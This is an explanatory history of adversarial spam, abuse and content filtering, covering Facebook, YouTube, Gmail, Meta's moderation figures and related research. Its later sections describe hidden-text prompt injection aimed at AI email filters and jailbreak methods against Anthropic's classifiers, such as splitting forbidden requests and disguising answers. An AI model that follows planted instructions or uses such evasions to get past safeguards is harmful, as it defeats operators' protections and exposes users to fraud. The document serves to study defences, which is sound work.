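By 2021, Facebook was using features that were much harder for attackers to control. An account's owner decides how many friend requests to send, but not how many its friends send. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that computes over 20,000 features for each account, many of them from its friends, groups and devices, and from the accounts connected to those.

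Training on so many features requires many labels. The system first learned from about 32 million accounts labeled abusive based on user reports, simple rules and known attacks, and from 260 million presumed legitimate. Many of these labels were wrong. A second stage then learned from 240,000 human-reviewed accounts. Xu and colleagues tested the system on accounts that had already passed Facebook's earlier checks. When they set the threshold so that 95% of flagged accounts were abusive, it found half of the abusive accounts. A classifier that used only each account's own behavior could not reach 95% precision at any threshold.

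Attackers had sometimes adapted to Facebook's new detection systems within hours. Facebook received no reports of such adaptation to the system that Xu and colleagues describe, which had been running for over two years. Over a month of measurement, an average of 3.8% of accounts were abusive, and Xu and colleagues estimate that 5.2% would have been without the system. That estimate is probably a little high, because it assumes that attackers would have created just as many accounts if Facebook had removed fewer. A month is also too short to rule out slow adaptation.

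Other detectors did not last as well. According to *Adversarial machine learning for protecting against online manipulation* (Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues, 2021), researchers from 2011 onwards proposed features that seemed able to identify sophisticated social media bots, but the features soon stopped working well.

Xu and colleagues also explain why a new filter can perform better in a trial than after its full launch. If Facebook tries the filter on a small group of users, attackers lose little and have no reason to adapt. They adapt once it covers everyone, and its performance drops. Xu and colleagues expect the cycle to settle at an equilibrium if both sides keep up a constant effort, which counts as keeping pace in this report because the work continues.

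### What a retrained model forgets

In 2018 David Freeman, one of Xu's co-authors, pointed out that filters can stop recognizing old attacks, a problem already seen in SpamAssassin. When a filter successfully blocks an attack, it removes the examples it would need to keep recognizing that attack.

Suppose 300 of every 1,000 abusive messages in January advertise a fake lottery. The filter learns to block them, the senders switch to other messages, and by June only 3 in 1,000 mention a lottery. A model trained only on June's messages could miss every lottery message and still catch 99.7% of that month's abusive messages. The usual test on current messages would not reveal the loss, and the senders could resume the lottery messages in July.

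Engineers can keep old examples in the training data, but the collection grows, and examples of what was normal behavior years ago may mislead the model. On Facebook, a change to the user interface could suddenly alter the meaning of a feature.

Another precaution is a holdout group, a small random sample of users or actions that the filter flags but does not block. Facebook used holdouts to check, for example, whether people rejected the friend requests that a classifier had labelled unwanted. Holdouts provide labels that blocking would have prevented. They also let some abuse through, so Facebook did not use them for every kind of abuse, and they can't provide examples of an attack that nobody is attempting.

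### Rules that people disagree about

A link to a fake login page is phishing under any policy, but whether a post is hate speech depends on a rule the platform wrote and can change, and on how a reviewer reads it.

For *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024), Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider gave their labellers a definition of hate speech, training and a discussion session before the labellers began work on German examples. The labellers still disagreed about whether the definition protected migrants from countries such as France and the United States. They were also unsure about posts that quoted hate speech without showing whether the writer approved, and about calls for violence that named no group. The researchers settled each question, rewrote the instructions and corrected the existing labels. A platform that clarifies its policy also has to update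 its instructions and correct old labels, but for far more examples.

Language changes too. *HALTT* (2026), a study of hateful vocabulary over more than a century, reviews earlier research and notes that hate speech classifiers consistently do much worse on posts written long before or after their training data.

### Paying people to fool a classifier

Real evaders don't keep records of their attempts, so researchers have hired people to play the part. In 2019 Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that a classifier would accept as safe. After collecting 1,000 successful messages, they retrained the classifier and started again. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, published at a conference in 2021, ran four rounds of about 10,000 entries each, both hateful and harmless,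 written by 20 trained annotators. The German study also had four rounds. The table shows how often entries fooled the current model:

| Study | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinan and colleagues | 74% | 31% | 18% | – |
| Vidgen and colleagues | 54.7% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.7% |
| Goldzycher and colleagues | 41.3% | 34.5% | – | 31–38% |

The German study has no comparable figure for its third round, in which the researchers ran a million newspaper sentences through the model to look for false alarms. People checked 3,227 of the sentences it flagged and found that only 48 were hate speech.

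In all three studies the models became harder to fool. They also mostly kept what they had learned. Vidgen and colleagues tested each model on entries from every round, using a score out of 100 that averages F1 for hateful and harmless entries:

| Model | Round 1 entries | Round 2 entries | Round 3 entries | Round 4 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any rounds | 45 | 54 | 66 | 61 |
| Trained through round 1 | 90 | 66 | 63 | 61 |
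| Trained through round 2 | 91 | 77 | 77 | 75 |
| Trained through round 3 | 92 | 78 | 76 | 76 |
| Trained on round 4 alone | 72 | 77 | 77 | 70 |

Models whose training data still included the earlier rounds did not get worse on them. The model trained on round 4 alone scored 20 points lower on round 1 entries than the model trained through round 3, and it also scored lower on round 4 entries. Adding the third round's 10,000 entries changed no score in the table by more than about a point.

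Dinan and colleagues found that retraining slightly lowered their model's scores on older data. Their second retrained model had an F1 of 79.0% on messages from the first round and 64.4% on those from the second. After the third round, these scores fell to 78.2% and 62.1%. On ordinary comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, F1 fell from 83.3% before the experiment to 78.0% at the end. Still, messages written to fool the model were much more useful for training than the same number of ordinary offensive ones. On the third round, the model trained on the crowdworkers' evasions scored 59.9%, while a model trained on 3,000 ordinary messages scored 13.7%.

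Dinan and colleagues then changed the task by showing workers part of a conversation and asking for an offensive reply. A "yes" is harmless by itself but not as an answer to someone who asks whether to hurt themselves. Workers could score up to five points by fooling the model. Their average had dropped from 4.56 in the first round to 1.6 in the third, but it rose to 2.89 once they were replying to a conversation. The model had become good at judging single messages, but its training didn't cover replies that were offensive only in context.

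### Do the rounds converge?

In the study by Vidgen and colleagues, the share of entries that fooled the model fell by about 20 percentage points, then by 6.5, then by 0.1, to around 28%. Four data points are too few to tell whether the share had levelled off or was still slowly declining. Every round took about 10,000 new entries, so the work did not decrease.

The annotators writing the entries also gained experience, and the researchers gave them lists of known weaknesses in round 2 and sent them to real hate sites for inspiration in rounds 3 and 4. The model may have kept improving while the annotators improved just as fast. On a separate set of tests for hate speech classifiers, accuracy rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the fourth, though the tests covered weaknesses similar to those the annotators had been exploiting.

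Agreement among the labellers also fell, from 0.82 in round 2 to 0.55 and then 0.52, on a scale where 1 means they always agree and 0 means they agree only as often as chance would predict. More of the hate in the later rounds was implicit, and people disagree more about implicit hate. Some of the model's remaining "errors" may therefore be cases that other labellers would have classified as the model did.

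*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) describes a much longer experiment with a different task. Over 20 rounds, crowdworkers wrote statements about ten short passages, and a model classified whether each statement followed from its passage. Each round produced 550 statements and took about a day. A second group of workers wrote statements for a model that the researchers never updated.

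The workers fooled the frozen model about equally often throughout, which suggests that they were not getting much better at the task, but they fooled the updated model less and less often. For the first four rounds, statements written without a model to fool were better training data, but by the end the model trained on the evasions made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on those statements. It reached 84.4% accuracy on a separate test written by experts, on which people scored 93.2%.

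Wallace and colleagues stopped after 20 rounds because the gains were shrinking. By then the model had trained on about 700 examples per passage, but it still made more than twice as many errors as people and was no better than before on statements about other passages. A newer model trained on the same statements reached 85.8% accuracy, so the data were not the only limit.

This is the best evidence from these experiments that the gains from retraining on evasions level off, and they did so with the error rate still above that of humans. But the workers earned a small bonus for each success and stopped when the researchers did, whereas a scammer who finds one message that works can send it a million times.

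### Prevalence

Since the late 2010s, platforms have estimated how much abuse users see. The usual measure is prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks the rules. YouTube calls its version the violative view rate. Google's *Transparency Report* explains that YouTube samples views, sends the videos to reviewers and calculates the percentage that broke the rules, excluding spam.

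Estimating the share of views that go to rule-breaking content requires large samples because violations are rare. If the share is 0.05%, a random sample of 20,000 views will contain ten violations on average, but chance could easily make that five or fifteen.

YouTube's violative view rate started at 72 views in 10,000 in the last quarter of 2017, according to *Youtube violative view rate transparency stat*, a copy of a 2021 Verge article on thevergetoday.pages.dev. By the last quarter of 2020 it had fallen to between 16 and 18. Facebook's hate speech series begins later and shows a similar decline, from 10 or 11 views in 10,000 in the third quarter of 2020 to 3 a year later and about 2 during 2022, which left little room for it to fall further.

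Fake accounts never showed such a drop. Social Media Today notes that Meta, Facebook's parent company, put them at 5% of its audience for a long time before lowering the figure to 4%. Meta (2026) estimated 4% of daily users for the third quarter of 2025 and 5% for the fourth. Between those quarters, the number of fake accounts it acted against rose from 692 million to 1.1 billion. If people had simply created more fake accounts, both numbers would be expected to rise.

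Meta's recent figures for other content are mostly flat. The exceptions come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), published in March, and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which runs to the end of June:

| Content | Before | After | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent and graphic, Facebook | 0.19–0.20% (Q3 2025) | 0.15–0.16% (Q4 2025) | Adjusted its detection technology |
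| Nudity and sexual activity, Instagram | 0.06–0.07% (Q3 2025) | 0.09–0.11% (Q4 2025) | Changed how it trains reviewers and organizes reviews |
| Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% (Q4 2025) | 0.07–0.08% (Q2 2026) | Used language models to close gaps in enforcement |
| Violent and graphic, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% (Q4 2025) | 0.20–0.21% (Q2 2026) | Real-world events |

The four changes are similar in size, but Meta credits its filters with only two of them. The measured increase on Instagram may not be real. If reviewers mark 4 more views in every 10,000 as violations, measured prevalence rises by 0.04 percentage points even if users see the same content as before. When prevalence is this low, a small change in labelling can affect the measurement more than a large improvement in the classifier.

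### When the rule changes

A platform can also change the prevalence of violations by changing its rules. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 views are of posts that break a hate speech rule, and a new version of the rule permits the posts behind four of those views. Prevalence falls by 40%, although neither the posts nor the filter has changed. The old training labels for the newly permitted posts are now wrong. Helmbold and Long modelled this kind of drift as gradual, but a new policy changes many labels in one day.

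For some years the rules mostly became stricter. YouTube tightened its hate speech policy in June 2019, and TechSpot's *YouTube's updated hate speech policies are proving effective* reports a fivefold increase that quarter in the videos and channels YouTube removed for hate speech. In 2020 Facebook banned blackface and some kinds of more implicit hate speech, according to AdExchanger's *The amount of hate speech Facebook found on its platform doubled* (2020). As late as 2025, a stricter gambling policy slightly raised YouTube's violative view rate, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

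In January 2025, Meta loosened its hate speech rules, including those on posts about immigrants and LGBTQ people, and said it would require higher confidence from its filters before they removed a post. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta also stopped actively looking for violations other than the most serious ones, such as child exploitation and terrorism.

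Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had halved while prevalence was largely unchanged for most problems. Harassment rose slightly, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction in mistakes at more than 75%. But Engadget noted a steep drop in removals for hateful content, and a filter that removes much less will make fewer mistakes even if it is no more accurate.

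Meta measures the prevalence of hate speech against the rules in force at the time, so a flat figure is hard to interpret across this change. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes a 2026 study that found a large increase in hate speech after Meta reduced moderation. Meta questioned the conclusions and said its own data showed hate speech had remained stable throughout 2025. Both could be right if much of the increase was in posts that the new rules allow. Testing this would require a sample of posts from before and after January 2025, labelled under both versions of the rules.

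Meta has since begun publishing a worldwide figure for mistakes. In the first half of 2026, about 91% of its enforcement actions on Facebook and about 92% on Instagram were correct. Meta had also said that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content in late 2025. The two figures are consistent. If a platform removes 1,000 of every 100,000 posts and 91% of the removals are correct, it makes 90 mistakes, which is 9% of removals but only 0.09% of posts. The people who label the samples sometimes make mistakes too, according to Meta's *precision metric*, so Meta may have two people review a case and a third decide if they disagree.

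### What a ban costs the platform

The threshold formula at the start weighed the harm of blocking a legitimate sender against the harm to a recipient of letting abuse through. An advertising platform also loses money when it bans a paying customer, even a fraudulent one.

In November 2025 Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. According to Reuters, Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems predicted with at least 95% certainty that the advertiser was committing fraud. It charged other suspects higher prices to discourage them. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not supposed to take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue.

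Meta replied that the documents gave a selective view of its work. It called the 10% estimate rough and too broad because it included many legitimate advertisements, and said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. It also said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months. Meta later reported that it removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone complained.

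By the original formula, a threshold of 95% makes sense if banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as keeping a fraudulent one. Revenue gives another route to the same threshold. Let F be the harm of banning an honest advertiser, N the harm of keeping a fraudulent one, and R the revenue the platform loses by banning either. A ban is then worthwhile for the platform when the probability of fraud is greater than

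(F + R) / (F + N)

If F and N are both 100 and the platform ignores revenue, the threshold is 50%. If R is 90, it rises to 95%. With a threshold that high, a platform can leave a great deal of fraud in place even if its classifier is good. These values are invented, and nobody outside Meta knows which values would describe its decisions.

Higher prices for suspects make fraud less profitable, as the costs in the equilibrium models do. They also bring in money from fraudsters who are willing to pay.

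### Language models as moderators

A conventional classifier learns a policy from thousands of labelled examples, so a new policy requires new labels. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can apply the written policy directly to a post. If the policy's wording changes, the platform can update the model's instructions the same day, though it still has to check that the model applies them correctly.

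Such models were already competitive in 2024. Goldzycher and colleagues tested a range of commercial moderation services and language models on their German examples, and only OpenAI's GPT-4 scored above 80 out of 100. The comparison somewhat favors the tested systems, because annotators had written many of the examples to fool a different model.

Meta tested more advanced AI enforcement systems during 2025 and began deploying them in stages in 2026. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* says that the systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. User reports of accounts impersonating well-known people fell by 80%, because the systems considered how an account behaved as well as whether its name matched. These gains, together with the fall in nudity on Facebook, are large for a company whose prevalence figures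 had mostly stopped changing.

These gains are also early. Xu and colleagues had warned that a filter looks best before evaders have a reason to study it, and Meta has not published how these systems perform after months of use. Reports of impersonation may have fallen partly because the remaining impostors are more convincing.

Meta is also using AI to measure prevalence, and said in March 2026 that its next reports would reflect this. Meta may therefore have changed how it measures nudity, as well as how it removes it, between the end of 2025 and mid-2026, when the reported prevalence of nudity fell. If similar models both remove posts and measure prevalence, the measurement may miss the same posts as the filter, and measured prevalence will fall when evaders succeed. Regular checks by people who can't see the model's classification would catch this, but they require the human labelling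 that the models are replacing.

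## 2015 to 2026: neural filters and machine-written spam

Email providers adopted neural networks several years before Meta used language models to moderate posts. Google added them in July 2015 to the machine-learning filter Gmail had used from the start, according to eWeek's *Google Taps Neural Network Tech to Bolster Anti-Spam Efforts* (2015).

Neural filters handle context better than Naive Bayes, which gives "free" the same weight in "free prize" as in "are you free on Friday?" A neural filter turns each word into a list of numbers and combines the lists in its layers, so the same word can count for or against a message depending on the words around it. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, compare each word with the others in the message.

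Engineers can also pre-train such a network on a huge amount of ordinary, unlabelled text and then adjust it on labelled spam. During pre-training, the network learns that "prize" and "award" appear in similar sentences. It may then recognize a reworded offer even if none of its labelled examples used the new words.

### What Gmail's percentages count

When Google announced the change, it said that less than 0.1% of the mail in an average Gmail inbox was spam and that the false-positive rate was 0.05%, according to TechRadar's *Google is building the ultimate spam-killing AI*. The inbox figure is a percentage of the mail that reaches users, while Kumaran's 2019 claim that Gmail blocked more than 99.9% of abuse gives a percentage of all the abuse sent. The two figures agree only if about half of incoming mail is spam.

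Neither percentage shows how many unwanted messages people receive. If spam grows tenfold and the filter still blocks 99.9%, ten times as many spam messages get through. The percentage can also rise even if the filter hasn't improved. Suppose a filter misses 1,000 of a million spam messages, and spammers then send another million so crude that the filter catches them all. Its recall rises from 99.9% to 99.95%, but users still receive the same 1,000 spam messages.

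### How RETVec reads misspelled words

A neural filter has to turn text into numbers before it can use what it learned in pre-training. Some systems look up each word in a table and treat any word that isn't there as "unknown". Others split unfamiliar words into familiar fragments, so "fr.ee" might become "fr", a full stop and "ee". Either way, a disguised spelling can hide a word that suggests spam, as it did from the word-counting filters of 2003.

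Google built a replacement called RETVec, which Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RETVec*, describe. It works in two steps:

1. It takes up to 16 characters of a word and writes each one's standard computer code as 24 binary digits. Every word becomes a string of 384 zeros and ones, whatever its language or spelling.
2. A small network with 230,000 adjustable weights compresses the string into 256 numbers, which the spam filter then uses.

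The first step already makes some misspellings look similar to the original. For example, "free" and "fr3e" differ in only 4 of the 384 digits. But inserting a character shifts all the later ones, which can change many digits, so the second step has to be trained to treat the two spellings as similar.

Bursztein and colleagues trained RETVec on 88.8 million distinct words from 157 languages and 8.9 million random strings. They made 20 versions of each, 16 of them with up to four typing errors. Training moved the vectors for versions of the same word closer together and the vectors for different words further apart. In 2003, programmers had also countered many evasions with one change, by removing punctuation from disguised words. RETVec counters more evasions, but people still had to choose the 22 kinds of error it trained on.

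In a laboratory test on news articles, three automated attacks that altered characters fooled a classifier 71% of the time when it used a common fragment-based method and 45% of the time when it used RETVec. RETVec isn't designed to help when a spammer chooses different words.

Google (2023) announced that RETVec improved Gmail's spam detection rate by 38%. According to the RETVec paper, the new model caught 38% of the spam the old one would have missed. Recall rose by about 0.51 percentage points, which implies an increase from roughly 98.7% to 99.2%. A 38% increase in the share of all spam caught would be impossible for a filter that already caught more than 73%.

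Bursztein and colleagues measured this with the threshold set to block 0.8% of legitimate mail. That is far above Gmail's 0.05%, but they were testing one model on an internal data set, and Gmail combines several defences. Google also reported that false positives fell by 19.4% and the model's use of Google's specialized AI chips fell by 83%. The lower chip use matters for the four measurements set out at the start, because models that need less computation reduce the work of running and retraining a filter. But Google didn't report how the gain in recall changed once spammers had had time to adapt to the new filter.

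### Do newer models age more slowly?

If pre-trained networks recognize new wording, they might need less retraining. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SpamDam*, tested how such filters age on text-message spam. They collected 76,577 spam messages from screenshots that people had posted on Twitter and its Chinese counterpart Weibo between January 2018 and September 2023. They then trained four filters on messages from successively longer periods, all starting from the same pre-trained transformer, BERT. The table shows the recall they report for the first quarter of each year, leaving out quarters that fall within a filter's training period:

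| Trained on data up to | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 76.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% | 82.6% | 71.0% | 78.1% |
| 2015 | 72.6% | 68.4% | 52.3% | 73.5% | 66.2% | 70.3% |
| 2018 | – | 99.1% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.3% |
| 2021 | – | – | – | – | 99.9% | 100% |

The oldest filter caught 99.0% of the spam held back from its own 2012 collection, so its recall fell by 16 to 39 percentage points. Adding messages from 2018 to the training data brought recall back to about 99%, and that filter's recall then fell by less than a percentage point in four years. Further retraining still helped. In early 2022, the 2018 filter missed 1.3% of spam and the 2021 filter missed 0.15%, a reduction of almost 90%.

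All four filters used the same model, so the model can't explain why the others seem to age and this one hardly does. The 2012 filter was trained on about 600 spam messages, all in English, while most of the later messages were in other languages, including Chinese, Indonesian and Spanish. Its recall rose and fell instead of declining steadily, and the 2015 filter did worse than the 2012 one in every quarter shown. Much of the apparent ageing is probably due to how little the early training data covered.

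False positives are a bigger problem. All the legitimate messages in the training data came from the 2012 and 2015 collections. When Li and colleagues tested a filter trained on all the years against a set that included ordinary tweets, it flagged 71% of the legitimate messages. Adding tweets to the training data cut false positives to 0.7% and lowered recall to 96.4%. The ageing test recorded only recall, and a filter that treats most unfamiliar text as spam will have high recall in any year. The 2018 filter's steady performance may therefore be partly due to the flaw that spoiled the Enron tests, where a filter could do well by telling old text from new.

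In *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, Fernando and Komninos (2026) studied the web addresses used in phishing messages, rather than the messages, and recorded false positives. They took about 10,000 addresses, phishing and legitimate, from each of four collections spanning 2016 to 2024, and described each address by up to 75 features, such as its digits and redirections. A random forest trained on the 2016 addresses caught 86.3% of the phishing addresses in that collection but 56.9% of those in the 2024 collection.

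They added a layer that measures how close each address is to known phishing and known legitimate addresses. The layer reverses the classifier's verdict if the address is much closer to the other group. They did not test retraining.

| Trained on | Tested on | Recall | Recall with the extra layer | False positives | False positives with the extra layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2019 | 56.2% | 74.3% | 21.4% | 9.1% |
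| 2016 | 2021 | 65.9% | 75.2% | 33.4% | 19.8% |
| 2016 | 2024 | 56.9% | 74.1% | 19.3% | 10.3% |
| 2019 | 2021 | 75.9% | 84.0% | 21.5% | 13.7% |
| 2019 | 2024 | 68.1% | 78.6% | 19.7% | 16.4% |
| 2021 | 2024 | 68.9% | 81.4% | 19.7% | 18.2% |

The layer recovered 17 of the 29 points lost by 2024, although it needs its own labelled examples for calibration. Some of the gain may come from a better classifier rather than from correcting for the age of the training data. With the layer, the forest trained on 2019 data caught 84.0% of the phishing from 2021, while an ordinary forest trained on 2021 data caught 78.4%.

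A small neural network aged about as badly. It caught 77.0% of the phishing in the 2016 collection, but only 48.2% in 2019 and 55.3% in 2024. Using a neural network is therefore not enough to slow ageing, though this one was not pre-trained and used the same kind of hand-chosen features as the forest.

Freshly trained filters also did worse on newer addresses. The forest's recall fell from 86.3% on the 2016 collection to 83.1% for 2019 and 78.4% for 2021, while false positives rose from 10.8% to 16.9%. The TREC tests had found no such decline for spam between 2004 and 2006. If the collections are comparable, phishers were getting better at evading even freshly trained filters, at least those that see only the address. But the collections came from different sources, so the later ones may have been harder to classify. Such a filter produces too many false positives to be used alone.

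The clearest case of a filter ageing slowly comes from malware detection. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 language model read reports of what each malicious program did when it ran, such as which files it changed, and write rules to detect that behaviour. They discarded every rule that matched a harmless program in the training data and combined the rest with Gemini's own verdicts and a conventional classifier.

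Saul and colleagues trained the system on programs from September 2019 and earlier and tested it on the following 12 months. The conventional classifier's F1 score fell from 0.975 to 0.91, while the combined system's score stayed at 0.975. The combined system averaged 0.982 over the whole test, slightly better than the 0.978 of a conventional classifier updated monthly.

Behaviour is harder to change than a file's appearance, because a program that steals files has to open them. Facebook had chosen features for the same reason. But Gemini 3 came out years after the malware in the test, and its training data may have included later reports on those programs or their descendants. The malware writers also had no chance to respond to the rules. The result suggests that a filter can stay accurate for longer if its features are hard to change, but it isn't yet evidence of convergence.

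### How much spam language models write

Spammers began using language models too. The best measurement is in the security company Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). Barracuda and researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago ran a detector of machine-written text on unwanted and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. People almost certainly wrote the messages sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the researchers could measure the detector's false positives by counting how many of those messages it flagged.

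By April 2025, 51% of spam was machine-written. The share was only 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. According to DIGIT, the machine-written share of spam rose sharply in March 2024 and fluctuated from July onward.

Machine-written messages were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than messages written by people, but were no more urgent. Some were reworded versions of one another, which suggests that senders were testing different wordings. The study's lead author, Wei Hao, told TechRepublic (*AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*) that attackers were mainly using AI to evade filters and remove mistakes. His adviser, Asaf Cidon, was not yet concerned, as long as the spam was only text.

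The study covers only messages that Barracuda had detected, so it doesn't show whether filters catch machine-written spam less often than human-written spam. Suppose spammers send 1,000 messages of each kind, and a filter catches 900 of the machine-written ones and 990 of the human-written ones. Machine-written messages would make up 48% of the caught mail, although the filter had missed ten times as many of them. The share would also be 48% if the filter caught both kinds equally well and people wrote slightly more of the spam. Measuring the difference in catch rates would require a sample of delivered mail too.

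Experiments with recipients better show what the models add. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) tested four kinds of phishing email on 101 people. Of those sent generic messages, 12% clicked a link, compared with 54% for personalized messages written by human experts, 54% for fully automated personalized ones, and 56% for automated ones with some human help. The groups were small, but *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, with 7,700 participants, also found that personalization increased clicks. Automated personalized messages drew almost three times as many as generic ones, and it made no difference whether a person or a model had written the generic messages.

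Language models help phishers mainly by reducing the work of personalizing messages. Earlier phishers could write carefully to one target or send the same message to a million people, but tailoring a message to each of the million would have taken an enormous amount of labour.

Language models can also detect these messages. In the experiment with 101 people, the researchers also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, classify 381 emails. It classified about 97% of them correctly and produced no false positives. Like the one-week test by Sahami and colleagues, this test is too small to show that false positives are rare enough for a mail service.

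### Old tricks against new filters

Padding spam with innocent words, a tactic Lowd and Meek measured in 2005, still works on some neural filters. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) tested filters built on BERT and on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Every filter missed all the spam when words or sentences were added at the very beginning of a message. Padding at the end had mixed results. The researchers think position matters because the models interpret later text in light of what came first. Spammers might avoid padding the start, where the recipient would see it, unless they can hide the words.

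In July 2026, Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reported a phishing campaign that hid harmless text, such as random stories or project notes, in each message. The company had detected more than a million of these messages since April, promising gift cards or expiring reward points. Spammers in 2003 had hidden such text by writing it in white on a white background. The new messages used several hiding methods at once, so that the text would stay invisible if one failed. Other messages had invisible text inserted into the middle of suspicious phrases, much as earlier spammers had split words with HTML comments.

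According to Barracuda, language models are vulnerable because they often process an email's source code without knowing which parts the recipient will see. A short phishing message inside a long, pleasant hidden story may then look harmless. Language models also write the stories, at almost no cost and with different wording each time, so a filter can't recognize them from earlier copies.

Barracuda doesn't report how often the trick worked. It counted only the messages it caught, and it sells protection against them. But other evidence confirms that hidden text has become common again. Cisco's security research group, Talos, examined more than a year of email from March 2024 onwards and found hidden content far more often in spam than in legitimate mail. A filter can therefore treat hidden content as evidence of spam, as filters had done with numeric codes.

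Barracuda mainly advises analyzing what the user sees, not only the source code. POPFile already attempted this in 2003, when it took too many resources for large mail services. The trick works when developers build a new filter without this step, just as SpamAssassin's 2009 release missed old spam that earlier releases had caught. The senders had also set up valid DKIM signatures, so the authentication that large providers now require of bulk senders would not have exposed them.

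A second kind of hidden text is meant to manipulate the AI model that checks the message. Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* reports that the company Sublime Security found scammers using this technique. Unlike a word-counting filter, which only adds up evidence, a language model can follow instructions, and it may not reliably distinguish its operator's instructions from those in the message.

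Retraining still works against tricks that engineers know about. Li and colleagues inserted up to five invisible control characters into spam text messages, and 20% of the altered messages got past their filter. They then retrained the filter on 1,125 successful evasions made by this and two similar methods, and the success rate fell to 4.8%. As in Lowd and Meek's experiment, they tested the retrained filter against the same methods that had produced its new training data.

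Retraining also remains vulnerable to poisoned data. Li and colleagues had gathered their spam from public complaints, which anyone can fake. They simulated an attacker who posts harmless messages containing a company's name and reports them as spam. When these messages made up 1% of the spam examples, the retrained filter blocked up to 54% of other harmless messages that mentioned the company. Its overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so a routine test could easily miss the damage.

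### Does automation change the balance?

Automation has reduced the work for both spammers and filter developers. RETVec greatly reduced the computing needed by one of Gmail's models. Written instructions to a language model can replace labelled examples, as in content moderation, though not always well. In a test by Li and colleagues on 100 spam and 100 legitimate text messages, GPT-4 caught 90% of the spam and blocked 11% of the legitimate messages. Their own filter, trained on spam and tweets, caught 98% and blocked 4%. Newer language models may do better, but a mail service would have to pay to run one on every message.

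Machine writing seems to have changed bulk spam little so far. By Kaspersky's count, spam's share of email barely moved between 2023 and 2025, while spammers came to use language models for a large part of the writing. This makes sense because a bulk spammer could always send one text to millions of people. Rewriting each message at one cent per thousand would add $10 per million messages, more than twice what the Storm pharmacy campaign would have earned an independent spammer. It would therefore be profitable only if it greatly increased sales.

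Automation probably shortens the cycle of evasion and retraining more than it changes whether spammers or filters are ahead. Spammers can produce new wordings as soon as a filter blocks the old ones, and engineers can retrain a cheaper model sooner. This is an inference from costs, because no provider has published both yearly error rates and the work behind them for this period.

Personalized phishing is more likely to shift the balance because it weakens the retraining loop. When a million people receive the same message, the first few hundred reports can protect almost everyone else. If every message is different, those reports help only when the messages share something else, such as a link, a domain or a sending account. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* reports that even these traces are becoming less useful. Security teams see thousands that never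 appear twice, and attached files often have unique fingerprints although they do the same thing. Conversational attacks, which accounted for 18% of the malicious emails identified in 2025, may contain no link or file, only a plausible request for a reply.

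## 2022 to 2026: the same loop applied to AI systems

Companies that build language models also have to defend their own products. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, users began looking for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help its developer has forbidden. Attackers also use prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in a web page or an email so that an AI assistant that reads it follows them instead of the user's. Developers collect these attacks, label them, and train the model or a separate filter on them.

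### Filters around a model

Anthropic built classifiers that check users' requests to its Claude models and the models' answers. Its engineers write a "constitution", a list of rules about what the models may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making a chemical weapon. The engineers generate artificial training examples from these rules, so they have labelled data before anyone attacks the filter.

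Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of testing by people looking for a universal jailbreak, one that works for many questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power. An updated version cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial attacks from 86% to 4.4%.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed. Some attackers split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, and others got the model to disguise its answer. The classifiers had judged requests and answers separately, so a disguised answer could look innocent. Anthropic replaced them with a classifier that reads the two together, which more than halved the number of successful attacks but took 50% more computing. The improvement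 came from changing what the filter looked at, as it had when filter makers removed punctuation from disguised words.

To reduce the computation required, the engineers added a probe, a small classifier that uses the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The model already computes these numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. It screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to stronger classifiers. The threshold for flagging a conversation can be low because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

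| | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Result of attack tests | 4.4% of artificial attacks succeeded | one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts |
| Universal jailbreaks found | one | none by January 2026 |

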